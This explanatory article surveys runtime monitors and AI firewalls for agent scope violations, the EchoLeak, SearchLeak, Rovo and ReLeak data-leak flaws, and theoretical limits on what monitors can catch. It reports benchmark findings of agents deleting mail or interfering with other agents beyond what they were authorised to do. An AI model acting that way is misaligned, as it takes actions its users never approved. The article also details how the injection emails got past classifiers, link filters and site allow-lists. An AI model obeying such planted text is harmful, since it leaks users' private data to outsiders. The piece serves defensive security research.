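# Detecting scope violations in AI agents at runtime, and the limits of AI firewalls

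## Scope violations, AI firewalls and where monitors sit

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools such as email, file search or a browser. A scope violation happens when an agent uses data, or takes an action, beyond what its user authorised for the task. An outsider may have caused it by planting text for the agent to read, or the agent may have overstepped on its own while pursuing the task. Two kinds of software are designed to catch these violations while the agent is running. AI firewalls screen the text entering and leaving the model and block what looks malicious. Other monitors track which data the agent reads and where it sends that data. The violations each kind can catch depend heavily on where it sits in the agent's workings.

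### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model and a program around it, called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model returns a final message. Each prompt contains the whole of the previous one until the conversation grows so long that the harness has to condense it.

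A model's context is all the text it receives at a given step, including the user's request and whatever the tools have returned, which may include an email from a stranger. The harness labels the items by kind, but the labels are only a hint to the model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why no firm barrier exists between these kinds of text. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this because a database engine has separate channels for commands and data. A language model has only one channel, and it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything in it. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

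In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The attacker needs no access to the agent. According to the US standards body NIST (2025), controlling some resource that the model will take in while it runs is enough. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it.

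Current attacks are often less crude. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email reads like a routine follow-up about restructuring materials, with a list of action items. Further down, it claims that the recipient's "assistant tool" has full authorisation to fetch an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In tests where the user asked for deep research on the day's emails, the attack worked half the time.

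### One request, three runs

Suppose an office assistant can read and send mail and open files on the company drive. An accounts manager asks it to tell a supplier who has written about a late invoice that payment goes out on Friday, and to send this month's payroll total to the finance director.

In the authorised run, the assistant reads the supplier's email, opens the payroll file, emails the total to the finance director and replies to the supplier with the date. The task needs all four tool calls.

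Now suppose the supplier's email has an extra paragraph asking that replies include the current salary list "for vendor reconciliation". The assistant still makes four calls to the same tools and writes to the same two people, but its reply to the supplier now contains every employee's salary. This is exfiltration, the movement of private data to someone not entitled to it.

The leak can also happen without an attacker. The supplier might ask why the money is late, and the assistant might explain that wages came first this month and attach the payroll file as evidence.

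### What counts as a scope violation

The security group Aim Labs introduced the term "LLM scope violation" in 2025, when it reported the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, uses the term for cases where an attacker's instructions in untrusted input make the model attend to trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Ravia ties this to the principle of least privilege, which holds that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. Someone who emails a company from outside should not have access to its files, but can exploit the access of the model that reads the email.

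The EchoLeak email could pass for instructions to its human recipient, so a filter had trouble recognising it as an attack on a model. Ravia hoped that a narrower term for what the attack does would lead to a more exact defence, much as the term "stack overflow" helped engineers build protections against one kind of memory error.

Under this definition, sending the salary list in response to instructions in the email is a scope violation, but attaching the payroll file to be helpful is not, even though the effect on employees is nearly the same.

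Later work studies scope violations that occur without an attacker. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, separates the set of actions that the platform permits, *P*, from the smaller set that the agent's instructions assign to it, *D*. A violation is any action that changes something and lies in *P* but outside *D*. Kanchi excluded prompt injection and had pairs of agents work on shared infrastructure, where each could interfere with the other's job. When the agents competed for reward and the prompt listed the interfering action along with its payoff, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it in all 52 episodes. When the prompt did not list the action, none of the three models in that experiment took it, although the tool remained available. Two newer Claude models did not interfere in any of the 100 episodes of a similar test.

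Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, count scope violations even when there is no attacker and no harm. In their opening example, a user asks an agent which messages in her inbox she could archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some. Nothing important is lost, but she had asked only for suggestions. The paper's benchmark scores each run separately on whether the agent completed the task and whether it did something the user had not authorised. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. They did so more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious injections (17.6%).

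Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and deliberately left the unauthorised route open, so the 19.2% does not estimate how often agents overstep in daily use. The comparison between ordinary pressure and injection matters more here, because even a perfect injection detector would have had nothing to detect in the ordinary-pressure runs. The problem also occurs outside laboratories. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in delegation, records 498 instances of agents acting outside the intended scope of a task, and 276 of agents taking consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without asking.

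*ScopeBench* (2026) defines the judgement a monitor has to make as a label *y*(*a*, τ, σ) for each tool call *a*, where τ is the run the call belongs to and σ is the statement of scope. The label is 1 if the call violates the scope and 0 if it does not. A run counts as a violation if at least one of its calls violates the scope. The call alone does not determine the label. For example, "Send mail to the supplier" could be exactly what the manager wanted or a serious leak, depending on what the assistant put in the message and what the manager had asked for.

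### Five places to watch

The first place to put a monitor is at the model's input, where it has the full text of the supplier's email before the model reads it, but often little else. A request for a salary list could be an injection or a clumsy question meant for a person. OpenAI compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

A filter at the other end screens the text coming out, in this case the assistant's closing message to the manager. In the bad run, the assistant may write only that both emails have been sent. Bolin points out that an agent's output also includes tool calls, which can change things directly. Screening the closing message helps mainly when the message itself leaks the data, as in EchoLeak, where an image's address contained the stolen text.

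Tool calls come in between. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) compares the controls that companies install here. A gateway relays requests between the harness and its tools, and can inspect the content of each one. The harness's own permission system can inspect the tool's name, its arguments and the surrounding session. Either could read the outgoing email, including the salaries, if the call passes through it. But the figures alone do not show where they came from or whether the manager wanted them sent.

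A monitor has to follow data from one call to the next to find out where it came from. It marks the payroll file as a source, where data enters the agent, and outgoing mail as a sink, where data can leave. Information-flow control does this with labels that travel with the data. This tracking can separate the authorised run from the leak, because payroll data reaches the supplier only in the leak. But the model had both the payroll file and the supplier's email in its context when it wrote the reply, so the monitor also needs a way to tell which of them the reply drew on.

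A monitor can also sit lower down, in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can record which programs open which files and network connections. Toyoda and colleagues note that it observes nearly every action of the agent's processes, including those that never pass through a gateway, such as a script opening its own connection. But its records contain no message content, do not identify the tool call or session behind an event, and include activity from unrelated programs. For the office assistant, the records of the good run and the bad one would look much the same, with a file opened and some traffic to the mail server.

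Wherever it sits, a monitor also needs a statement of what the manager authorised, which has to come from the request itself or from a policy written in advance.

### Inline checks and later alerts

An inline check makes the agent wait, so the email to the supplier isn't sent until the check passes it. An alert comes after the action has started or taken effect. Many products offer both. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, which documents a screening service, describes an "inspect only" mode, which logs suspicious text and lets it through, and an "inspect and block" mode. Even in the blocking mode, Model Armor only returns a verdict, and the application that called it has to do the blocking.

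OpenAI's developer documentation describes a similar choice. A check can finish before the agent starts or run in parallel with it. Running the check in parallel saves time, but the agent may have done some of its work by the time the check fails. Developers can also make the run pause before a sensitive tool call until a person approves or rejects it.

Alerts can be useful even when they don't block an attack. David C recommends logging tool use, and perhaps the model's full input and output, reasoning that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so their failed attempts may show up in the logs before one succeeds.

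### What AI firewalls do

Vendors sell AI firewalls under that name and as guardrails. Agent Security Index's directory *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* listed 17 in November 2026. Akamai's *Firewall for AI* is typical. Akamai says it checks incoming prompts for injections and policy violations, and responses for leaked data and toxic content. The most important part here is the detector, a classifier that scores a piece of text as injection or not.

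Some products also check what passes between the agent and its tools. Microsoft's Foundry platform lets customers run classifiers at four points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool points are still in preview. A Foundry feature called Prompt Shields looks for attacks written by the user and attacks hidden in documents. The document scan can run on tool responses as well as user input. For the office assistant, scanning tool responses matters most, because the supplier's email reaches the model in a tool response.

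According to Google Cloud, Model Armor inspects each prompt and each response independently and keeps no conversation history, so it would treat the supplier's email and the assistant's reply as two unrelated texts. It also does not decode text in Base64 or similar encodings.

Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* describes a broader design. One component, PromptGuard, scans incoming text for phrasing typical of attacks. Another, AlignmentCheck, compares the agent's behaviour with the user's goal. In Meta's example, a travel-planning agent reads a review page containing a hidden instruction to summarise the user's chat history and send it to an outside address. If PromptGuard misses the instruction, AlignmentCheck should halt the agent when it turns from planning a trip to summarising the chat. The example shows how the parts are meant to work together, but no measurements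 support it. AlignmentCheck is at least suited to detecting scope violations, because it checks behaviour against a goal, and in principle it could flag the helpfully attached payroll file too.

OpenAI is sceptical of the classifier approach. It writes that "AI firewalling" does not usually catch fully developed attacks, but gives no figures.

### Error rates

Three numbers recur in tests of these systems:

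- The true-positive rate is the share of real injections that a detector flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags by mistake.
- The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

Lowering a detector's threshold tends to raise both its true-positive rate and its false-positive rate, so it catches more injections but also stops more ordinary mail. Google Cloud advises caution with its most sensitive setting for this reason. When injections are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than real catches. If one email in 1,000 contains an injection, a detector with a 90% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate will flag, on average, about ten harmless emails and 0.9 injections, or roughly eleven false alarms for every real catch.

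The attack success rate measures the whole system, so it can differ a lot from the share of injections the detector misses. The model may not follow an injection that got past the detector. If the operator has set the detector only to log, an injection can succeed even though the detector flagged it.

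## EchoLeak: a reported flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found that one email from outside a company could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data from inside it. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak, and Microsoft fixed it that spring. The two companies made it public on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Copilot, which companies were using for daily work, already had an injection classifier and several other safeguards, but they failed to stop this attack.

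### How the attack worked

Copilot answers employees' questions about their work. Before the model answers, a search step gathers relevant material from the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats, and adds it to the model's context. Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but anyone can email an employee, so an outsider can add text to the material that Copilot searches.

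To exploit this, an attacker would email an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, the search step might pick up the email along with internal documents. The model would follow the email's instructions and write sensitive data from its context into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it would send the address, including the data, toward the attacker's server. The leak could include anything in the context, such as earlier chat messages or files that Copilot had fetched.

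Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim does not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack works only if the victim asks Copilot a question and the search step selects the email. A short email would match only a few questions, so Aim Labs wrote a long one with sections on many common personnel topics. It repeated the instructions in each section, guessing that Copilot's search would treat the sections as separate pieces. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but does not say how often.

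### The four safeguards

The first safeguard was Microsoft's injection classifier, XPIA (short for "cross-prompt injection attack"), which should have stopped the email before the model read it. Aim Labs got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot. Ravia blames a shortage of training data, because injections can be on any topic and in any tone or language, and few good collections of real ones exist.

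The next defense was a filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers before the employee could see them. This should have blocked any link with company data hidden in its address. However, the filter missed some of the less common ways to write a link in Markdown, the formatting language Copilot uses. It had the same gap for images, which suited the attacker better because a browser loads them without a click.

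The browser enforced the third safeguard, a list of the sites from which Copilot's page could load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser would have blocked a direct request. But the list included many Microsoft services, and one of them, part of Teams, would fetch any address it received. The browser could therefore send its request to Teams, which would pass it on to the attacker's server. Aim Labs had first found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but that route worked only if the employee accepted an invitation from the attacker.

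Finally, Copilot normally cites the material behind its answers, which could have alerted the employee that it had used a stranger's email. The email included a request, supposedly for compliance reasons, never to refer to it, and Copilot did not cite it. Citation relied on the same model that the attacker was already steering. A citation would also have come too late, since the browser requests the image as soon as the answer appears.

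The second and third failures were conventional web security bugs, which an engineer can fix by covering the missing link formats or by stopping the Teams service from fetching arbitrary addresses. The classifier has no such definite fix. It misclassified the purpose of a piece of text, and a version retrained on the EchoLeak email could still misclassify the next one.

Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and in May found further security problems around the flaw. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's chief technology officer, told her that five months was very long for this kind of problem. He said this was partly because the flaw was new, so it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them.

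Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based entirely on public documents, mentions two changes. Copilot now strips embedded images and the troublesome kind of link from incoming outside content, and it has options to restrict its use of outside messages in certain contexts. If these second-hand reports are right, Microsoft mostly limited what can enter and leave Copilot. Neither change requires software to recognise a malicious email.

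### Why the email looked harmless

The first safeguard shows the main problem for text filters, which is that ordinary emails often ask the recipient to gather documents or keep something confidential. A classifier strict enough to stop the EchoLeak email would probably stop many of those too. Ravia calls detecting such an email "inherently difficult", though not impossible.

The email was dangerous mainly because of what the model could access while reading it. At a company with no AI assistant, the same text would have done nothing unless a person acted on it. The classifier scored only the text and did not account for the model's access.

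Aim Labs therefore looked at where the email came from and what data it sought. Ravia's "core red flag" is that an email from outside the company referred to information beyond the email itself, and so was an attempt to get internal data. To apply this test, a monitor must track the email's origin and which data the model used in response. An attacker would find it harder to make the email come from inside the company than to keep rewording it.

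However, an email's origin is not enough to identify a scope violation. In the earlier example of the office assistant, the supplier also writes from outside the company, and the accounts manager wants the assistant to send a useful reply about the late invoice, which has to include a payment date from inside the company. Aim Labs' definition exempts uses of data that the user has explicitly consented to, but the email's origin doesn't show which uses those are.

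Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of a leak that researchers had already found in a dozen products (Willison, 2025). He attributes such leaks to the "lethal trifecta", his term for a system with access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. A defender who removes any one of these can prevent the leak without recognising the attack. For Copilot, the ability to send data out is probably the easiest to give up, since an assistant that can't read an employee's mail or files would be of little use.

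Reddy and Gujral reach a similar view. They predict which of eight defences would work against each part of the attack. They think strict limits on where images can load from would stop the zero-click leak, but that separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt would not be enough. They also expect that restricting Copilot to internal sources by default would fail, which seems to conflict with their remark elsewhere that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses unknown outsiders' emails to answer questions about internal projects. One sentence refers to coverage "in our tests", but they state in the limitations section that they ran no experiments, so their comparison is best read as informed opinion.

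### What a vulnerability report can prove

Microsoft confirmed the bypass, gave it a CVE number and changed the product. One working attack is enough to disprove any claim that the safeguards could not be bypassed.

EchoLeak doesn't show how often injection classifiers fail. Aim's researchers spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot in search of a weakness, and Ravia's report describes the route that eventually worked. The report doesn't include a count of the emails the classifier blocked along the way or a sample of ordinary attacks for comparison. The same classifier may have blocked thousands of cruder injections during those months, or hardly any. Estimating its true-positive rate would require testing it on a large set of injections that weren't chosen because they had succeeded.

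Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Such scores reflect how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much damage would follow. They do not estimate how many attackers have tried it or how many attempts would succeed.

Microsoft told Fortune that EchoLeak had not affected its customers, and SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Microsoft found no evidence of attackers using the flaw. The second statement is a little weaker, because it depends on whether Microsoft's records would distinguish a leak from the ordinary image requests passing through Teams.

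Aim Security also had a commercial interest in Ravia's report, which ends by offering the company's own real-time guardrail against scope violations without giving any test results for it. The report also claims that existing public guardrails do not stop this kind of attack, although the only safeguards it describes defeating are Microsoft's. Because of Aim's commercial interest, the claims about its own guardrail and other companies' guardrails need separate evidence. There is little reason to doubt the flaw itself, since Microsoft had a strong incentive to dispute it and did not.

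### Later leaks in Copilot and other assistants

Researchers have since reported similar flaws in several assistants. Many of the reports concern Copilot, but that may only be because more people have looked for flaws in it.

One case outside Microsoft involved Rovo, an AI agent made by the software company Atlassian. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a zero-click leak in which an indirect injection made Rovo send project tickets and internal documents to an attacker. An organisation-level control on web search failed to prevent the leak, so defences that restrict a channel can also fail. In August 2026, *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that a single crafted link could also make Rovo leak company data. Atlassian has fixed this second flaw.

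Coding assistants have the same weakness. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) covers a flaw in Kiro that an attacker could exploit by planting content in a project workspace. The leak began after a developer opened the workspace and sent the agent a message, as anyone starting to use it normally would.

Another Copilot flaw, SearchLeak, got past a safeguard that ran too late. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes how researchers at the security company Varonis hid instructions in a link to a genuine Microsoft address. When an employee clicked it, Copilot's enterprise search ran the instructions, found the data and put it in an image address. Copilot's safeguard turned such images into harmless text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer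 as it arrived, so it had already requested the image. The browser's list of permitted sites failed much as it had in EchoLeak, this time because it included Bing, whose image search would fetch any address it received.

Microsoft gave SearchLeak a CVE number on 4 June 2026 and fixed it on its own servers. The Next Web does not specify whether the fix changed the timing of the clean-up, closed the route through Bing or did something else. Varonis had already found a one-click leak in the personal version of Copilot, which Microsoft patched in January 2026, and it found another, called CoSnitch, that summer. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, CoSnitch combined malicious links with false entries planted in Copilot's memory.

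The closest successor to EchoLeak came from the same team, which had joined Cato Networks when that company bought Aim Security. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot on 3 December 2026. All three began with an email that the victim never had to open, and Microsoft's injection defences failed to block any of them. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes the three ways out:

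| Way out | How the data left | Date of Microsoft's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Copilot ran a program in a sandbox that should have had no network access, and the program sent the data out | 17 September 2026 |
| Saved files | Copilot saved a document containing a link loaded with data, and Microsoft's background processing followed the link | 11 November 2026 |
| Images | Copilot put data in an image address, and Bing fetched it | 15 November 2026 |

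Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so the last patch came about three to three and a half months after the report. Cato knows of no affected customers.

Microsoft seems to have fixed the three attacks by closing, one at a time, the routes by which data could leave. It patched them on different days over two months, whereas a filter that reliably caught the emails all three relied on would have stopped them at once. Closing a route works however the attacker words the email, but someone has to find each route first. Faisal notes that Copilot's newer abilities, such as writing files and running code, have each given data another way to leave.

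A known route for stealing data can be hard to close completely. Microsoft received Cato's reports at least seven weeks after SearchLeak got its CVE number, and one of them described an attack that again used Bing to send the data out.

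## What theory says monitors can and cannot catch

Some limits apply to every version of a monitor, however much a vendor improves the particular safeguards that EchoLeak and its successors got past. These limits come from the information the monitor receives, its computing power, and the fact that it usually observes only one run at a time.

### The same sentence from two senders

The office assistant should probably comply if the accounts manager types "Please send me the current salary list", but the same sentence in the supplier's email is an injection. A filter that receives only the sentence has to score it the same way both times, so it will either block the manager's request or allow the supplier's. Running the filter only on incoming mail doesn't solve this, because an outside payroll bureau might have a good reason to ask for the same list.

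Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses a classical statistical bound to put a number on this kind of limit. Let *P*₀ be the distribution of harmless inputs and *P*₁ the distribution of harmful ones. A monitor's balanced accuracy, BA, is the average of two shares: the harmful inputs it blocks and the harmless inputs it passes. For any monitor,

BA ≤ ½ + ½ TV(*P*₀, *P*₁).

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when harmful and harmless inputs look exactly alike and 1 when they never do. At 0, no filter can do better than chance, and at 0.6, the best possible filter is 80% accurate. Crude injections look very different from business mail, so the highest possible accuracy for catching them is high. If an attacker phrases the injection as an ordinary business request, that limit falls towards 50%, and further training of the filter cannot raise it.

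If the filter also receives the sender's identity and the user's request, it can distinguish the two salary-list messages. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves a related result about the trade-off between misses and false alarms. For each share of violations an operator is willing to miss, there is a minimum share of legitimate actions that the monitor must block. No combination of judges working from the same information can get below that minimum, but extra information can lower it and never raises it. The context argument therefore counts against filters that read text in isolation, but not against a judge that knows the task.

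Even a judge that knows the task cannot settle every case. The manager never decided whether the assistant could tell the supplier why the payment was late, so the judge cannot determine whether doing so would be within scope.

A judge that reads the whole conversation also reads whatever the attacker put there. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) examines a privacy defence that instructs the model to check identity and consent when someone requests information. If an attacker makes the exchange look like something other than a request, the model never starts the check. The paper concludes that a decision based on text the attacker controls is open to the same manipulation as the agent. Its own defence checks every call that writes or shares data, regardless of how the model interprets the exchange. This defence still uses a language model to compare protected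 records with the outgoing text, but that model does not read the conversation.

Judges can also fail to use information they have. Xu asked nine models, none newer than Claude Sonnet 4, to spot replies in which an assistant had given a customer someone else's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was the wrong kind of data, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address. A 20-line script caught every case, while the models averaged 60.9%. Adding one sentence about what to check raised the average for the seven models Xu retested from 58.9% to 83.8%.

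### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A firewall's detector runs on everything the agent reads, so it has to be fast and use little compute. It is therefore usually much smaller than the model it protects, and an attacker can exploit this by writing text that the model can interpret but the detector can't. For example, Model Armor does not decode Base64, but many language models can.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internals can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that there are cryptographic puzzles that nobody can solve in less than a set amount of computing time.

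The assumption about speed fits most commercial firewalls. The assumption about internals fits a company that rents its model, though the model's developer could inspect them. Cryptographers have several candidate constructions for the puzzles. As a guide to practice, the result is weakest in its existence claim, "there are language models". Ball and colleagues constructed a model for their proof, and they accept that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem does not show that Copilot or any other product behaves like that model, or estimate how many real attacks a filter would miss.

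They defend the result by pointing to cryptography, where weaknesses that once looked artificial have later caused real losses. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed only theoretical. This is a good reason to distrust any promise that a filter will catch everything, but it isn't evidence that filters usually fail.

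An operator could instead make the filter as capable as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the operator would then have to ensure that the filter was trustworthy, and might as well use it in place of the model. The objection is strong if the model is malicious. In an indirect injection, though, the model is typically sound and an outsider has misled it. A second copy of the model, given no tools and one narrow question, could still help as a filter, although the same text might mislead both copies.

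A monitor can also check what the agent does. A reply containing the salary list is readable when it goes out, however cleverly the supplier worded the email. Under a separate theorem by Ball and colleagues, an output filter can fail even if it runs for longer than the model. But the theorem concerns outputs whose harm is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that quietly steers a company away from certain clients. The harm in sending a supplier a plain list of salaries is not hard to recognise, though it might be if the list were coded.

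OpenAI also favours limits on actions, and compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to mislead the worker sometimes, so it caps the refunds.

### What a monitor can enforce by watching one run

A monitor can enforce some rules, such as a cap on refunds. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what such rules have in common. He considered mechanisms that observe a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating system access controls work this way. These mechanisms can observe what the program has done so far, but not what it will do later or what it would have done with different data.

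Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. And any run that breaks the rule must do so at a definite step. Computer scientists call these rules safety properties. They all have the form "this never happens", and the monitor enforces them by refusing the first forbidden step.

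The rule "The assistant never emails the salary list to an outsider" has this form, but "The supplier eventually gets a reply" does not, because the assistant might still answer, however long the supplier has waited. A monitor that can delay actions can enforce a few more rules. For example, it can ensure that every payment has a confirmation by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. Ray shows that this doesn't work for a monitor that must allow or refuse each tool call immediately, since a payment cannot be recalled once sent.

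The right form is necessary for enforcing a rule, but not sufficient. The monitor must be able to stop the agent, the agent must not be able to tamper with the monitor, and the rule must cover every way of performing the forbidden action. Schneider notes that a program may have many ways to send a message, some deeply buried, and a rule against sending is of little use if it misses one.

Ray extends the analysis to language-model agents and adds the condition that the monitor must be able to tell correctly whether the forbidden thing is happening. Software can check exactly whether total transfers to one recipient exceed a limit. A rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients has the right form too, but something has to decide what counts as personal information. If a fallible classifier decides, enforcement is only as reliable as the classifier.

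### A leak with no payroll text in it

Now suppose the supplier asks whether the company could pay for a second order this month. The assistant opens the payroll file to see how much money is left. It answers "yes" if the payroll total is under £400,000 and "no" otherwise. The one-word answer contains no name, salary or total, but the supplier has learned something about the payroll.

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave a definition in 1982, called noninterference, that covers leaks like this. It requires that what an outsider observes must not depend on secret inputs. For any two runs *r* and *r′*, where *pub* stands for the inputs that are not secret and *out* for what the outsider observes,

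if *pub*(*r*) = *pub*(*r′*), then *out*(*r*) = *out*(*r′*).

Suppose the office assistant runs twice with the same request from the manager and the same email from the supplier. In the first run, the payroll total is £380,000 and the supplier gets "yes". In the second, the total is £420,000 and the supplier gets "no". The payroll total was the only input that differed, so the assistant has violated noninterference.

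A monitor that observes only one run cannot determine whether an assistant's answer leaks information from a file. Its record might show the assistant reading an email, opening the file and answering "yes". An assistant whose answer depends on the file's contents could produce that record, but so could one that always answers "yes" and leaks nothing. Because the monitor gives identical records the same verdict, it will be wrong about one of the two assistants.

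*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a short proof about agents. Any run agrees with itself, so a single run can never break a rule that requires pairs of runs to agree. However capable it is, a monitor that examines runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore let every run through and miss all of these leaks.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) allows policies to treat yes-or-no results more leniently than free text, because each result reveals at most one bit of information. But ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, enough to find a payroll total anywhere below £1,024,000 to within £1,000. Agents can also leak information without answering a question. Shim and colleagues describe agents that reveal which records are genuine by which ones they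 leave alone.

Tracking data by its origin has the same problem. If the monitor follows only text copied from the payroll file, it does not flag "yes". If it treats everything the assistant writes after opening the file as payroll data, it stops the "yes", but it also stops the authorised run, in which the assistant opens the payroll file for the finance director and then tells the supplier about Friday. A monitor that observes only one run has to block some harmless messages or miss some leaks.

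A monitor can often make a good guess, for instance if the model's written reasoning mentions the payroll total just before the answer. According to Xu, the logical result rules out certainty, but how accurate a monitor can be depends on how different leaking and harmless runs tend to look.

### Comparing two runs

These leaks appear only when runs are compared, so a monitor could compare them. Pandey and colleagues tested this with a scheduling assistant that is allowed to tell people when its user is free but not why she is busy. In one run, a busy slot held an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offered slot 10. In the other, the same busy slot held a confidential interview, and the assistant offered slot 11. Slots 10 and 11 were free in both runs, so neither offer looked wrong by itself.

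Nine language models judged each run step by step. Eight never blocked a step of the leaking pair in 30 trials. The other blocked something in three trials, compared with one trial for a harmless control. All nine blocked an obvious injected request to forward data in all 30 trials, so general leniency doesn't explain the missed leaks. When the models received both runs together, eight flagged the leak every time and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it 17 times.

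The researchers built the leaking pair with a solver to fit their theorem, so the experiment illustrates the limit but does not measure how often agents leak this way. They found no such leak in 80 episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%.

The comparison needs a real second run. In Xu's tests with customer data, models that had to imagine the second run scored 50.4%, no better than chance, mostly because they imagined the value they had just been shown. They averaged 90.0% with an actual second run and an explicit rule for comparing the two, and scored 65.8% with the second run but no rule.

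For the office assistant, this would mean repeating the task in a sandbox with a different payroll total and comparing the replies to the supplier. The operator would have to choose the new total carefully, because if £380,000 were changed to £390,000, the answer would still be "yes" and the comparison would miss the leak.

Language models also vary their wording from run to run, so the monitor needs a rule for which differences matter. When Xu's monitors compared only the requested piece of information, they caught 99.7% of leaks in it but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When they compared the whole reply, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of harmless replies. Small differences in behaviour also take many runs to detect. If the secret changes the probability of an answer by ε, the number of repeat runs needed grows in proportion to 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples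 the number of runs.

### Rules that are stricter than necessary

A monitor can still prevent this kind of leak by enforcing a stricter rule. A rule is sound if it forbids every run that contains the violation, even if it also forbids harmless runs. Schneider observes that monitors said to prevent information flow work this way. One of his examples is a rule against sending any message after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and blocks all sends in the second.

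For payroll data and outside recipients, the rule would bar the assistant from writing to anyone outside the company once it has opened the payroll file. This stops the "yes" and any other answer that might depend on the payroll. The rule is sound if it covers every route out and no payroll data was in the context at the start. The authorised run, as first described, breaks the rule because the reply to the supplier comes last. But the manager has already given the payment date, so the assistant could answer the supplier before opening the payroll file. The rule would then permit all four tool calls.

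Reordering does not always work. If an agent needs private data to decide what to tell an outsider, the strict rule forbids the task. Costa and colleagues judged full noninterference too restrictive for this reason. Their system restricts direct flows of data but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in long tasks, where restrictions accumulate as the agent reads more, until it can no longer do its job. Its system lets approved authorities make exceptions and logs each one, and the paper acknowledges that this falls short of general noninterference. *PACE* (2026), another defence for agents, also uses noninterference as a standard for comparison without claiming to achieve it.

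Noninterference can also forbid what the user wants. A calendar assistant that tells people when its owner is available discloses private data by design. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) therefore uses a different standard. It compares the agent with a hypothetical one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys planted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the hypothetical agent would not also reveal. Sending the calendar passes this test because a genuine meeting request would have produced the same disclosure, while sending a password-reset code fails because the hypothetical agent would not have sent it.

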